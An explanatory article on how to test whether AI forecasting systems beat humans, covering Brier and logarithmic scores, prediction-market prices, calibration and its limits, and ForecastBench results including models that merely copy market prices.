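# Testing whether an AI forecaster is better than humans: market profit, relative Brier scores and paired comparisons

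## What does it mean for an AI to forecast better than humans?

An AI forecaster is a computer system that estimates how likely future events are, such as a government falling before spring or US inflation exceeding 0.3% next month. Bookmakers, analysts and traders have long made such estimates, and in recent years researchers have begun to compare AI systems with them. Most of this work concerns judgmental forecasting, which draws on news articles, reports and experience, whereas statistical forecasting runs a mathematical model over tables of past data. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), a technical report from the investment firm Bridgewater, gives the example of a property whose neighbouring building has begun to tilt. Anyone who read about the tilt in the news would lower their estimate of the property's price, but a statistical model would miss it because its data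 has no column for it.

Whether an AI does this better than humans depends on how one scores a probability, and on which humans one has in mind.

### Forecasts and outcomes

A probability forecast is a number between 0 and 1 that answers a question about the future. The question must be worded precisely enough that people who disagree about the forecast will still agree about what happened. On Metaculus, an online platform that collects forecasts from thousands of people, each question has resolution criteria, which the site likens to a legal contract. After forecasting closes and the answer is known, an administrator resolves the question as Yes or No.

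Some forecasting questions don't count towards anyone's score. A question resolves as Ambiguous if reports conflict about what happened, and administrators annul it if the facts are clear but its wording doesn't cover them. *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) puts the historical annulment rate on Metaculus at about 8%. One of the paper's own questions failed because a US government shutdown halted the collection of the data it relied on.

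A single resolved question provides almost no evidence of how good a forecast was. Suppose one forecaster gave an event a 70% chance, another gave it 60%, and it happened. An observer who initially thought the two equally likely to be right should now give the first a 54% chance of being right. If the event had not happened, that chance would be 43%. As Bosse and colleagues explain, each question yields one draw from a distribution that nobody sees, so it takes many questions to tell a good 70% forecast from a poor 60% one.

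### The Brier score and the logarithmic score

A scoring rule turns a forecast and an outcome into a number, which researchers average over many questions. The most common rule in this field is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Here is an invented example with three questions.

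| Question | Forecast | Outcome | Squared difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the mayor win re-election? | 0.8 | 1 | 0.04 |
| Will the strike end by Friday? | 0.3 | 0 | 0.09 |
| Will the rocket launch this month? | 0.6 | 0 | 0.36 |
| **Average (the Brier score)** | | | **0.163** |

The rocket launch accounts for nearly three quarters of the total. The meteorologist Brier proposed the score in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950). He added up the squared differences for both possible outcomes, rain and no rain, so his scores run from 0 to 2 and need to be halved for comparison with the ones here.

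The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Higher is better, the maximum is 0, and there is no minimum. The three forecasts above gave 0.8, 0.7 and 0.4 to the actual outcomes, so their average score is −0.50. Someone who always answers 50% would average −0.69.

The logarithmic and Brier scores differ most near certainty. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares a forecaster who says 99% with one who says 99.9%. Under the logarithmic score, the second forecaster scores 0.009 higher than the first if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it does not. Under the Brier score, the second forecaster's penalty for being wrong is only 0.018 larger. This matters in practice because Metaculus bases its scores on the logarithm, while ForecastBench, the Forecasting Research Institute's continuously updated test for AI systems, uses a measure based on the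 Brier score, according to Epoch AI.

Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating their true beliefs. Many sensible-looking rules lack this property. One such rule gives forecasters a score equal to the probability they assigned to the actual outcome. In Metaculus' worked example, the question is whether a fair die will land on six. Under this rule, the honest answer of 17% scores 0.72 on average and an answer of 5% scores 0.80, so forecasters can improve their expected score by exaggerating.

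The Brier and logarithmic scores both reward a forecaster for stating the probability it believes. If it believes the probability is q and states p, its expected Brier score is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which simplifies to (p − q)² + q(1 − q) and is lowest, and therefore best, when p = q. The expected logarithmic score, q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), rises until p reaches q and then falls, so it is also best at p = q. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call such rules strictly proper because stating any other probability gives a worse expected score.

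The simplified Brier formula also shows why a score means little by itself. Let q now stand for the true chance of the event. The forecaster controls the first term, (p − q)², but the second, q(1 − q), depends only on the question. A forecaster who always gave the true chance would average 0.25 on coin tosses and less than 0.05 on events with a 95% chance. Someone with a Brier score of 0.10 on easy questions may therefore be a much worse forecaster than someone with 0.20 on hard ones. A plain hit rate has the same problem. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that getting every question right is unimpressive if the questions ask whether the sun will rise.

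When most questions resolve the same way, a constant forecast equal to the overall frequency can already score well, as Li, Li and Cong (2026) note in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*. In Brier's example of ten weather forecasts, it rained three times. On half of Brier's original scale, answering 30% every time would have scored 0.21, while the actual forecasts scored about 0.095. We need this comparison to see that the forecaster could tell wet days from dry ones.

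A comparison is fair only if both sides answer the same questions. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores from different sets of situations reflect both the forecaster's skill and how predictable the events were. For example, one season's weather may be easier to forecast than another's. Showing that an AI forecasts better than humans therefore requires human forecasts on the same questions, which often come from prediction markets.

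### How a prediction market works

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose value depends on a future event. The basic type, called "winner-takes-all" in *Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2004), pays $1 if the event happens and nothing if it does not. Someone who thinks the event has a 55% chance values the contract at 55 cents, so they have a reason to buy it at 40 cents, which pushes the price up. People who think the chance is below 40% have a reason to sell. The price at which buying and selling balance can be read as the probability of the event.

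That reading assumes that traders care only about their average winnings and not about risk. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find this reasonable for the small sums that people usually stake, but less so for events that would also affect the traders' wealth, such as a recession. The price also doesn't have to equal the traders' average belief. In *Makers and Takers*, a study of the US exchange Kalshi, Bürgi, Deng and Whelan (2026) describe a model in which all traders bet their whole wealth on the side they prefer, and a price of 40 cents is compatible with an average belief anywhere between 16% and 64%. Under other assumptions, the price equals the average belief exactly. This matters less for testing an AI, because researchers can score the price as a forecast whatever the traders believed.

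A trader faces several prices at once. The order book lists all open offers to buy and sell, with the amounts available. The highest offer to buy is the bid, the lowest offer to sell is the ask, and the gap between them is the spread. Bürgi and colleagues describe a Kalshi contract on whether US consumer prices would rise by more than 0.3% in April 2025. Six days before the official figure came out, the bid was 28 cents and the ask was 32 cents. A buyer could get only $33.60 worth of contracts at 32 cents, and further contracts cost 33 cents each. A market is liquid if the spread is narrow and large orders barely move the price.

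The last trade in that contract was at 28 cents, the midpoint of the spread was 30, and a new buyer would have paid 32. A researcher recording "the market's probability" has to pick one of these. Polymarket, another exchange, displays the midpoint unless the spread is wider than 10 cents, in which case it shows the last trade price.

Exchanges also charge fees, often only to the taker, the trader who accepts a standing offer instead of posting one. Polymarket's fee is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the price, so it peaks at 50 cents and shrinks towards 0 and $1; some markets have no fee. Kalshi used the same formula until April 2025, charging 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract before rounding. To make money in these markets, an AI must forecast better than the price by more than the cost of spreads and fees. Those costs hardly matter to someone who only uses the market price as a forecast.

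### Which humans?

A market price is only one human benchmark for an AI forecaster. The others differ in how hard they are to beat and in what beating them would mean.

| Reference | Where the forecast comes from | What beating it would mean |
|---|---|---|
| The average person | Members of the public answer a survey | The AI is more useful than asking someone with no special skill |
| A pooled crowd | Metaculus takes the median of its users' forecasts and gives recent ones more weight | The AI is more accurate than a number in which many individual errors have cancelled out |
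| A liquid market price | Traders buy and sell with money at stake | The AI has information or judgment that the price does not yet reflect |
| One superforecaster | A person with a long record of unusually accurate forecasts answers alone | The AI could stand in for a very good individual |
| A team of superforecasters | Several such people pool their forecasts | The AI outdoes some of the best human judgment anyone can assemble |

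An AI could beat the average person by a wide margin and still lose to every other reference in the table. It would then be "better than humans" only in a sense that few readers would have in mind. ForecastBench guards against this by using both the general public and superforecasters as baselines, as Epoch AI describes.

A crowd's combined forecast tends to score better than its typical member, partly because of arithmetic. Suppose three people give 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that then happens. Their Brier scores average 0.153, but the mean of their forecasts, 0.667, scores a better 0.111. Because the Brier score squares errors, the mean forecast never scores worse than the members' average score. The Metaculus Community Prediction is a median, which has no such guarantee, but Metaculus reports that it is still better than most of the forecasters who contribute to it. Beating the typical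 Metaculus user is therefore a much weaker achievement than beating the Community Prediction, even though both comparisons involve the same people and questions.

Superforecasters are rare, and Alur and colleagues note that forecasting talent in one field does not necessarily carry over to another. Beating one superforecaster on elections may therefore be weak evidence of how an AI would compare with humans on drug trials. Pooled forecasts are also harder to beat than one person's. Metaculus cites work by the political scientist Philip Tetlock in which pooled forecasts of geopolitical events outperformed those of professional intelligence analysts with access to classified information.

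The five references are hard to rank by accuracy. A market with $33.60 on offer at the best price may well be less accurate than a good crowd, and a crowd may include several superforecasters. Timing also matters because a market price can move within minutes of a news report, while a survey answer stays fixed. The references may also no longer be purely human. Metaculus excludes bots from its Community Prediction by default, but market prices have no such filter, and Astral Codex Ten describes companies whose AI systems already trade on Kalshi and Polymarket.

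### What an AI forecasting system is

An AI forecaster is usually a large language model, the kind of AI behind ChatGPT and Claude, combined with software that guides it through research and estimation. For example, Astral Codex Ten asked a system from the company FutureSearch how likely it was that the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. Within five minutes, and for $8, the system sent out subagents (copies of the model with their own tasks), cited 212 sources and answered 7%.

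The system that Alur and colleagues built has the usual parts. Several agents, each a run of a language model with a search tool, research the question independently. Each agent chooses its next search based on what it has found so far, and ends with a probability. Because these probabilities vary a lot from run to run, a supervisor agent looks for points where the agents disagree, runs more searches to settle them, and produces one combined forecast. A final statistical step moves that forecast away from 50%, since language models tend to give probabilities too close to 50%. For example, they may give 60% when 85% would be right.

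Other designs are simpler. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *LEAP* that many systems have one model read all the evidence together and give the final answer. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (2026), a paper on combining forecasts from several models, describes earlier systems that search for information, generate multiple forecasts and combine them.

A test result therefore applies to the whole system, including its search tool and its method of pooling forecasts, and the same model may do better or worse in a different system. Pooling helps machines for the same arithmetical reason it helps people, so an AI that averages ten runs has an advantage over a lone superforecaster that it would not have over a team.

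Researchers can test an AI forecaster against people in three main ways. One is to see whether it makes a profit by trading against a market price, though profit depends on its betting strategy as well as its forecasts. Another is to compare its Brier score with that of the market price on the same questions. The third is to pair it with human forecasters and look at the questions on which they disagree. A good calibration score, which shows that events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time, cannot replace any of these tests.

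## Why can a calibration score not settle it?

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen as often as it predicts, whichever probabilities it uses. Some prominent forecasters fall far short of this. *Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 2011), a survey of the theory, quotes Philip Tetlock's findings on ten-year forecasts that pundits made between 1985 and 2005. Optimists gave rosy scenarios a 65% chance, but these came true 15% of the time, and pessimists gave bleak scenarios a 70% chance, but these came true 12% of the time.

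A calibration test can expose a bad forecaster but cannot identify a good one, because a forecaster can be perfectly calibrated without knowing anything about any individual event.

### How researchers measure calibration

The usual calibration score is the expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort the forecasts into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%, and compare the average forecast in each bin with the share of those events that happened. The ECE is the average size of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin, so the best possible score is zero. Suppose a forecaster says 20% on 60 questions, of which 30% resolve Yes, and 70% on another 40, of which 75% resolve Yes. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.08.

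Researchers need bins because forecasters rarely repeat the same number, but small bins are noisy. If 20 events each have a true chance of 70%, the share that happens will miss 70% by about 8 percentage points on average, through luck alone. Even a forecaster who always knew the true chances would have a nonzero ECE on a short test.

### What else goes into a Brier score

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 that calibration is one of three components of the Brier score. To see this, group the questions by the forecast they received. For each group, let p be the forecast and f the share of events that happened. Let F be the share that happened across all the questions. Then:

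Brier score = average of (p − f)² − average of (f − F)² + F(1 − F)

The averages weight each group by its number of questions. The squared gap (p − f)² measures miscalibration, and is zero if the forecasts match the frequencies. Discrimination, (f − F)², is large when events happen much more often in some groups than in others, meaning the forecaster can tell likely events from unlikely ones. It lowers the Brier score, so more is better. The remaining part, F(1 − F), is the uncertainty of the questions, which the forecaster can't influence. It equals 0.25 if half the events happen and 0.09 if a tenth do.

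The formula comes from splitting up the squared errors within each group. Outcomes in a group have mean f, so their average squared distance from p is (p − f)² plus their variance, f(1 − f). Averaged over all groups, this variance equals F(1 − F) minus the discrimination. The formula is exact if every question in a group received the same forecast and approximate if researchers use wider bins that combine different forecasts.

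Here are three invented forecasters who answer the same questions, half of which resolve Yes. B and C each give a high forecast on half the questions and a low forecast on the other half, and both are on the correct side of 50% nine times in ten.

| Forecaster | Forecasts | Miscalibration | Discrimination | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Always 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
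| B | 90% or 10% | 0 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| C | 95% or 5% | 0.0025 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.0925 |

A and B are both perfectly calibrated, but A's forecasts contain no information about which events will happen. C is slightly overconfident, since events it gives a 95% chance happen only 90% of the time. Ranking the three by calibration would put A above C, even though C is nearly as accurate as B and far more useful than A for most purposes.

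Real tests produce similar reversals. Yang, Mahns and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Prophet*, compared AI models with market prices on 1,367 events from Kalshi, about three quarters of them in sports. Meta's model Llama-4-Scout had an ECE of 0.060, which was better than the market's 0.069. Its Brier score was 0.219, much worse than the market's 0.187. All five models that the paper highlights were better calibrated than the market, but only GPT-5 had a better Brier score, at 0.184. That lead of 0.003 is smaller than the margin of error on either score. (The paper treats ECE and Murphy's miscalibration as the same quantity, but ECE averages the gaps and Murphy's measure averages their squares. For C, the ECE is 0.05.)

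Calibration can also improve while a forecaster gets worse at distinguishing events that happen from those that don't. Li and colleagues applied Murphy's formula to forecasts by Claude Opus on Polymarket questions, which the model answered without searching for news. Its miscalibration was 0.023 on events that resolved before 2025 and 0.012 on events from mid-2025 onwards. Discrimination fell from 0.048 to 0.034, a loss slightly larger than the gain in calibration. The Brier score still improved, from 0.207 to 0.193, because the newer questions were less uncertain.

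### Who needs calibrated forecasts

Calibration matters to people who act on a forecast. Suppose a company can pay $8 to protect itself against a possible loss of $100. It should pay if the chance of the loss is above 8%. If it relies on C, it goes unprotected whenever C forecasts 5%, and because these losses happen 10% of the time, it loses $10 on average. When C forecasts 95%, the company pays the $8, so its average cost overall is $9. If it relied on A, it would always pay the $8, so in this case A is more useful than C.

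If protection costs $20, the order reverses. A's client still pays $20 every time, while C's client pays $20 half the time and otherwise loses $10 on average, for an average cost of $15. C is the better adviser whenever protection against the $100 loss costs between $10 and $90. A is better only when it costs between $5 and $10 or between $90 and $95. At other prices they do equally well.

Foster and Hart (2026), in *Proper Calibeating*, prove more generally that a user's regret equals the forecaster's calibration score, if that score is calculated from the user's own gains and losses. Regret is the amount the user loses by trusting the stated probabilities instead of choosing the best action for each group of questions that received the same forecast. In the example, C's client has an average regret of $1 when protection costs $8. A's client has no regret at any price, even at $20, where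 relying on A costs $5 more than relying on C. People can safely take a well-calibrated forecaster's numbers at face value, but those numbers may still contain very little information.

Calibration also matters to people who size bets by stated probabilities, as in Kelly betting, because they would stake too much on C's 95%. Yang and colleagues add that a risk-averse person can be better off with a well-calibrated forecaster, even one with a much worse Brier score.

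### Improving calibration after the fact

A forecaster can become better calibrated without learning anything new about the events. Suppose a forecaster gave a 70% chance of rain on many days, and it rained on 40% of them. Foster and Hart (2022) observe in *Calibeating* that one could replace every 70% with 40% and correct all the other forecasts in the same way. This would eliminate miscalibration and leave discrimination unchanged, so the Brier score would improve by exactly the amount of the miscalibration.

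This correction requires hindsight, but Foster and Hart prove that a forecaster can get the same improvement in the long run using only the past. Each time it is about to say 70%, it instead gives the share of events that happened on earlier occasions when it was about to say 70%. The guarantee holds for any sequence of events, even if the forecaster's errors change over time.

AI developers often use a smoother correction called Platt scaling. It converts each probability p to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), multiplies by a constant a, adds a constant b, and converts back to a probability. Developers choose a and b to fit questions that have already resolved. Values of a above 1 push forecasts away from 50%, which helps a system that is too cautious, and values below 1 pull forecasts towards 50%. With a = 0.75 and b = 0, C's forecasts of 95% and 5% become roughly 90% and 10%, the same as B's. No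 choice of a and b would help A, because its forecasts are all identical and would remain so after Platt scaling.

Metaculus tested this correction on bot forecasts from its tournaments in the first half of 2025. It improved their Brier score by 0.016 on binary questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice questions. The larger gain is about five times GPT-5's lead over the market in the Kalshi comparison, although the questions were different.

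Rescaling can therefore decide which side wins. Metaculus describes an AI system by Phan and colleagues that had a Brier score of 0.0999 on 177 past Metaculus questions, slightly worse than the human crowd's 0.0952. Platt scaling improved the AI's score to 0.0934, putting it ahead, but the researchers did not rescale the crowd's forecasts. The result also failed to replicate on other questions. Rescaled forecasts are better and worth using, but if only one side's forecasts are rescaled, a narrow win is weak evidence that this side knew more about the events.

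### How to pass a calibration test without knowing anything

Foster and Vohra proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* (1998) that a forecaster who knows nothing about the weather can pass a calibration test whatever the weather does. They treat forecasting as a game in which the forecaster states a chance of rain each day and an opponent, Nature, chooses the weather to make the forecaster look miscalibrated. Researchers often let this opponent see everything the forecaster does except its random choices, as Gupta and Ramdas explain in *Faster online calibration without randomization* (2022).

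If the forecaster makes no random choices, the opponent can predict every forecast. The opponent can then make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise, so the forecasts are always badly wrong. If the forecaster picks its forecasts partly at random, the opponent can no longer do this. Foster and Vohra showed that a suitable random method brings the forecasts and the frequencies as close together as one likes, with a probability close to 1, if the game goes on long enough.

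The survey by Foster and Vohra gives a short proof. If the opponent had to reveal its plan, including the odds of any random choices, the forecaster could work out the chance of rain each day, round it to, say, the nearest percentage point, and be well calibrated. The minimax theorem, a result about games in which one side's gain is the other's loss, shows that a player who can randomise can do this well without seeing the opponent's plan. So a single random method of forecasting must work against every plan.

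The forecaster has to learn each outcome before making its next forecast, and it needs many forecasts to reach a low calibration error. Gupta and Ramdas prove that this error generally shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of forecasts, so cutting it to a tenth takes a hundred times as many.

A better-designed test of a single forecaster would not solve the problem. Alvaro Sandroni proved in 2003 that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that meets two seemingly reasonable conditions. The test must end after a fixed number of forecasts, and it must be very likely to pass someone who states the true probabilities, whatever those are. The proof assumes that the forecaster knows the test, but keeping the test secret does not help, because the forecaster can prepare for a random mixture of all the tests it might face.

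Sandroni and Olszewski, in *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, likewise found that a tester who allows every possible theory cannot discredit strategic forecasters within any number of periods fixed in advance. There are ways around these results, but each requires the tester to give something up or ask for more:

- The tester can ask what the forecaster would have said if earlier events had turned out differently. Olszewski and Sandroni (2008), in *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests*, show that some tests of this kind are impossible to pass through ignorance.
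- The tester can start with beliefs about which patterns of events are plausible, and accept a small risk of failing a competent forecaster. Stewart showed in 2009 that effective tests are then generally possible.
- The tester can make cheating too hard to compute. Lance Fortnow and Rakesh Vohra designed a simple test that an ignorant forecaster could pass only if it could factor large numbers efficiently.

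These theorems give no reason to think that AI forecasters get good calibration scores by trickery. The methods in the proofs do not work if a test collects all its forecasts before any question resolves. But if an ignorant forecaster can guess what share of the questions in such a test will resolve Yes, it can be calibrated much more easily by giving that number every time.

The theorems also don't rule out showing that an AI forecasts better than humans, because they only concern whether one forecaster, judged alone, knows the true probabilities. Foster and Vohra point out that even a proper scoring rule cannot answer that question, because the tester would need to know in advance how good a score the events allow. They recommend using proper scoring rules to compare two forecasters instead.

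### Comparing forecasters with each other

Suppose two people claim to know the true probabilities and one of them does. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2008), in *Comparative Testing of Experts*, show that a simple test can identify that person. The tester multiplies together the probabilities each forecaster gave to what happened and picks the forecaster with the larger product, who is also the one with the better total logarithmic score. If A says 50% on each of 20 yes-or-no questions, and B gives 90% to one answer each time and is right on 18, B's product is almost 1,600 times A's.

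The tester needs no prior knowledge of the events and can calculate in advance how many forecasts the test needs for a given level of reliability. An uninformed forecaster is unlikely to win unless its probabilities are close to the true ones nearly all the time. This guarantee requires one of the two forecasters to be fully informed. Feinberg and Stewart (2008) note in *Testing Multiple Forecasters* that if all the forecasters are bluffing, the test cannot stop them from manipulating it jointly.

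Feinberg and Stewart propose a different test, cross-calibration, which checks whether each forecaster is calibrated on the questions that received a particular combination of forecasts. For example, one forecaster might give a 40% chance of rising unemployment on occasions when another gives 30%. Unemployment cannot rise both 40% and 30% of the time on those occasions, so if there are enough of them, at least one forecaster must fail. In the earlier example, A passes an ordinary calibration test but fails this one, because the event happens 90% of the time on the questions where A says 50% and B says 90%.

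A forecaster who knows the true probabilities is certain to pass in the long run, whatever the others do. If such a forecaster takes part, an uninformed one will fail except in a set of cases that is small in a technical sense. Unlike Al-Najjar and Weinstein's test, this one has no fixed limit on how long that will take. The forecasters must also answer simultaneously, which matters for AI because a system that sees the market price first can copy it and match the market without adding anything.

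The guarantees are weaker if nobody knows the true probabilities. This is the more realistic case for AI, since neither an AI nor a market knows the true chance of an election result. Feinberg and Stewart show that a stricter version of their test will almost always stop two uninformed forecasters from both passing, but only if the forecasters do not coordinate their random choices. One of them may still pass, and the stricter version may fail some forecasters who know the true probabilities. Winning a comparison would not show that the AI's probabilities are correct.

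Comparing Brier scores can still show that an AI's forecasts are closer to the truth than the market's. If a forecaster gives probability p to an event whose true chance is q, the expected Brier score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term is the same for every forecaster, so it cancels when a tester subtracts one forecaster's score from another's. The remaining difference depends only on how far each forecast was from q, and the tester can estimate it from outcomes without knowing q.

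The choice of scoring rule can affect how two forecasters compare, even when both are perfectly calibrated. Foster and Hart construct a case in which one such forecaster does at least as well as another under the Brier score but worse under a different proper scoring rule. Researchers should therefore choose the rule before they see any outcomes.

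## What does a Brier score relative to the market show?

A Brier score is hard to interpret without another forecaster's score on the same questions. AI systems are usually compared with market prices because these exist for thousands of questions. The comparison shows whether the AI's forecasts were more accurate than the prices. A separate test is needed to show whether the forecasts contained information that the prices did not reflect, since even less accurate forecasts can contain such information.

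### The score edge and the skill score

The score edge is the market's Brier score minus the forecaster's. It is positive if the forecaster was more accurate, and zero for a price copier, which submits the market price as its forecast. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, call it the Alpha Score and give the example of an event that the market puts at 60% and an AI at 80%. If the event happens, the squared error is 0.16 for the market and 0.04 for the AI, so the AI's edge is 0.12. If it does not happen, the errors are 0.36 and 0.64, and the edge is −0.28. On average, the AI has a positive edge if the event's true chance is above 70%, halfway between the two forecasts.

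The Brier skill score expresses the same comparison as a proportion. It is 1 minus the forecaster's Brier score divided by the market's.

Both measures apply to the superforecasters who answered ForecastBench questions in July 2024. By August 2026, 57 of their market questions had resolved. Dominus (2026) reports in *The Copier Line*, an analysis posted on an online forum, that the median superforecaster forecast had a Brier score of 0.0830 on those questions, compared with 0.1003 for the market price.

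- Score edge: 0.1003 − 0.0830 = 0.0173
- Skill score: 1 − 0.0830/0.1003 = 0.17, or 17%

The same edge on questions where the market scored 0.20 would be a skill of only 9%.

Even an edge as small as 0.0173 is hard to achieve. If the true chance of an event is q, the expected edge is (price − q)² − (forecast − q)². This is largest for a forecaster who always knows q, when it equals the squared error of the price, (price − q)². For that to average 0.0173, prices would have to miss the true chance by about 13 percentage points (as a root mean square). Either the prices on those 57 questions were quite far off, or the superforecasters were partly lucky.

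Nechepurenko and Shuvalov also split the edge using Murphy's formula. The uncertainty term cancels, so the edge equals the forecaster's advantage in discrimination plus its advantage in calibration. If the market is well calibrated, a forecaster can beat it only by better distinguishing likely events from unlikely ones.

A forecaster's possible edge over the market also depends on how certain the market price is. If events priced at 3 cents happen 3% of the time, the market's average Brier score on them is 0.029, so even perfect foresight would gain only 0.029 per question. At 50 cents, it would gain 0.25. In Dominus's data, half the market questions had prices within 5 cents of $0 or $1. The average forecaster did best relative to the market where the price was least certain. *TimeSeek* (2026), which tested AI forecasters at different points in a market's life, found the same pattern.

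Edges from different benchmarks are therefore not directly comparable. *ForecastGym* (Tao, Li and Fan, 2026) leaves out markets priced below 10% or above 90%, while ForecastBench includes many such markets. However, the mix of questions does not seem to explain the superforecasters' result. When Dominus adjusted for it, their edge changed only from 0.0173 to 0.0179.

### How ForecastBench scores market questions

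Karger, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *ForecastBench*, set up a test that asks only about events that have not happened yet. A new round starts every two weeks. Each round now has 500 questions of two kinds, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, in *How well can large language models predict the future?*, explained in October 2025:

- The 250 market questions come from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. One asks whether a human will set foot on Mars by 2030. (Some of these sites pool forecasts instead of running a market, but ForecastBench treats their crowd forecast as a price.)
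- Software generates the 250 dataset questions from regularly updated statistics. One asks whether the Philippines will have more riots than usual over a particular month.

The overall score gives dataset questions and market questions equal weight. Dataset questions have no market price, so only market questions can show whether a forecaster beats the market.

The organisers build each question set ten days before forecasts are due, to leave time to survey people. They record the market price on that day (the shown price) and include it with the question. The superforecasters saw it too, and Dominus quotes one who thought a price of 36% was about right. Each superforecaster first answered 20 randomly chosen questions alone, then saw the others' forecasts and could discuss them. The group's forecast on each question was the median, taken over an average of eight people.

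ForecastBench has two main leaderboards for AI systems. The baseline leaderboard covers models that receive neither tools nor the market price. Entrants on the tournament leaderboard receive the market price and can use any tools, including web search.

Entrants on the tournament board have answered different questions, since the superforecasters took part in 2024, before many of the AI systems existed. To adjust for difficulty, ForecastBench subtracts the market's squared error on each question from the forecaster's. This is the score edge with its sign reversed, so the figures below have their signs flipped to make positive numbers better. The adjustment assumes that the market is equally accurate in every round. If prices were less accurate in 2024 than in 2026, the superforecasters had an easier benchmark to beat than today's AI systems do.

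The original version of ForecastBench also scored unresolved questions by comparing forecasts with the latest crowd forecast. Dominus used only resolved questions, so the results below compare forecasts with what happened.

### Why the date of the price matters

ForecastBench scores tournament entrants against the market price on the day forecasts are due, which is ten days newer than the price entrants are shown. Dominus found 3,175 resolved questions with both prices available. On these questions, the due-date price had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the shown price had 0.0843, so an entrant who copied the shown price would have an edge of about −0.008.

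If ForecastBench used the older price as its reference, the bias would instead favor the AI. An AI that looked up the current price and submitted it would beat that reference by about 0.008 without doing any forecasting. That is more than twice GPT-5's lead over the market in the Kalshi comparison by Yang and colleagues. The Forecasting Research Institute told Dominus that it uses the due-date price because tournament entrants have tools, which makes the current price the appropriate standard.

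A reference price can also be too recent. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compared language models that could not search for news with prices on Manifold. The final price before a market closed reflected months of news that the models could not have known. The researchers therefore also compared the models with prices from the date when each model's training data ended. The models still did worse in this fairer comparison. The average of their forecasts had a Brier score twice as high as the market's in August 2025, when the newest model's training data ended.

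A fair comparison uses the market price when the forecaster commits to an answer. The superforecasters' edge of 0.0173 was measured against the due-date price, so their edge over the price they had seen was probably larger.

### How well does a price copier do?

Giving an AI the market price makes it much harder to tell what the AI can do by itself. In results that Bastani and colleagues reported in October 2025, GPT-4.5 was the best AI system on market questions, ahead of several newer models. Its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, and on 26 of 122 questions it gave the exact market price. The researchers concluded that several models were simply copying the prices.

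Some AI systems would have scored better by copying the market price. Alur and colleagues point out that the best AI system in the first ForecastBench results had a Brier score of 0.109 on market questions, even though it was given the price, which scored 0.096.

Dominus proposes marking a price copier's score on the leaderboard as a "copier line". ForecastBench reports results on the Brier Index, which *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* (Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds) defines as (1 − √Brier score) × 100. Perfect foresight gets 100, and always answering 50% gets 50. On market questions, ForecastBench first adjusts for difficulty by subtracting the forecaster's edge from the market's average Brier score, which was 0.0769 in August 2026. The superforecasters' edge was 0.0173, so their adjusted Brier score was 0.0769 − 0.0173 = 0.0596, which converts to an index of 75.6.

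| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions | Points above a copier of the shown price |
|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system (May 2026 version) | 76.6 | 5.7 |
| Superforecaster median | 75.6 | 4.7 |
| Copier of the due-date price | 72.3 | 1.3 |
| Copier of the shown price | 70.9 | 0 |
| ForecastBench's own baseline models, given the price | 68.1 | −2.8 |
| The same models, not given the price | 51.5 | −19.4 |

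The last two rows come from an experiment in which ForecastBench ran its own models on the same questions with and without showing them the market price. Without the price, the models did little better than always answering 50%. With it, they scored much better, but still worse than if they had simply copied the price, so on balance their adjustments to the price made the forecasts less accurate.

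*Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar effect in newer models that could search the web. When the models could look up the market price, their Brier scores ranged from 0.186 to 0.215, close to the market's 0.189, and none reliably beat the market. Without the price, the leading companies' models scored 0.055 to 0.075 worse. A difference that large could make one AI appear better than another only because it had seen the price.

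The Brier Index is not a proper scoring rule, as Kučinskas and colleagues acknowledged in a correction in March 2026. On a single question, the index is the probability given to the actual outcome, so forecasters can raise their expected index by stating more confidence than they have. The index for market questions also changes with the pool of questions. Between April and August 2026, the superforecasters' index fell from 80.3 to 75.6, although their forecasts and their score edge had not changed. The market's average Brier score had risen as more questions resolved, which lowers everyone's index but does not affect the score edge.

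### Has any entrant beaten the price?

Dominus tested the edge of the 527 entries with at least 50 resolved market questions each. Some entries are the same model with different prompts. For each entry, Dominus redrew the questions at random 2,000 times to see how much the average edge varied.

After a correction for running 527 tests at once, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market price and none were significantly better. Dominus describes this as the price shown to forecasters, but the edges are relative to the price on the due date, so an entry that copied the shown price perfectly could count as worse than the market. This probably does not change the overall result, because 204 of the 273 entries on the smaller published leaderboard scored no better than copying the shown price would have.

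Only two entries had a significantly positive edge before the correction:

| Entry | Score edge | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi AI's system | 0.0220 | 0.0055 to 0.0403 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | 0.0173 | 0.0016 to 0.0354 | 0.017 |

About 90 of the entries were not clearly worse than the market. Even if none of them was truly better, one would expect about two to pass an uncorrected test by luck.

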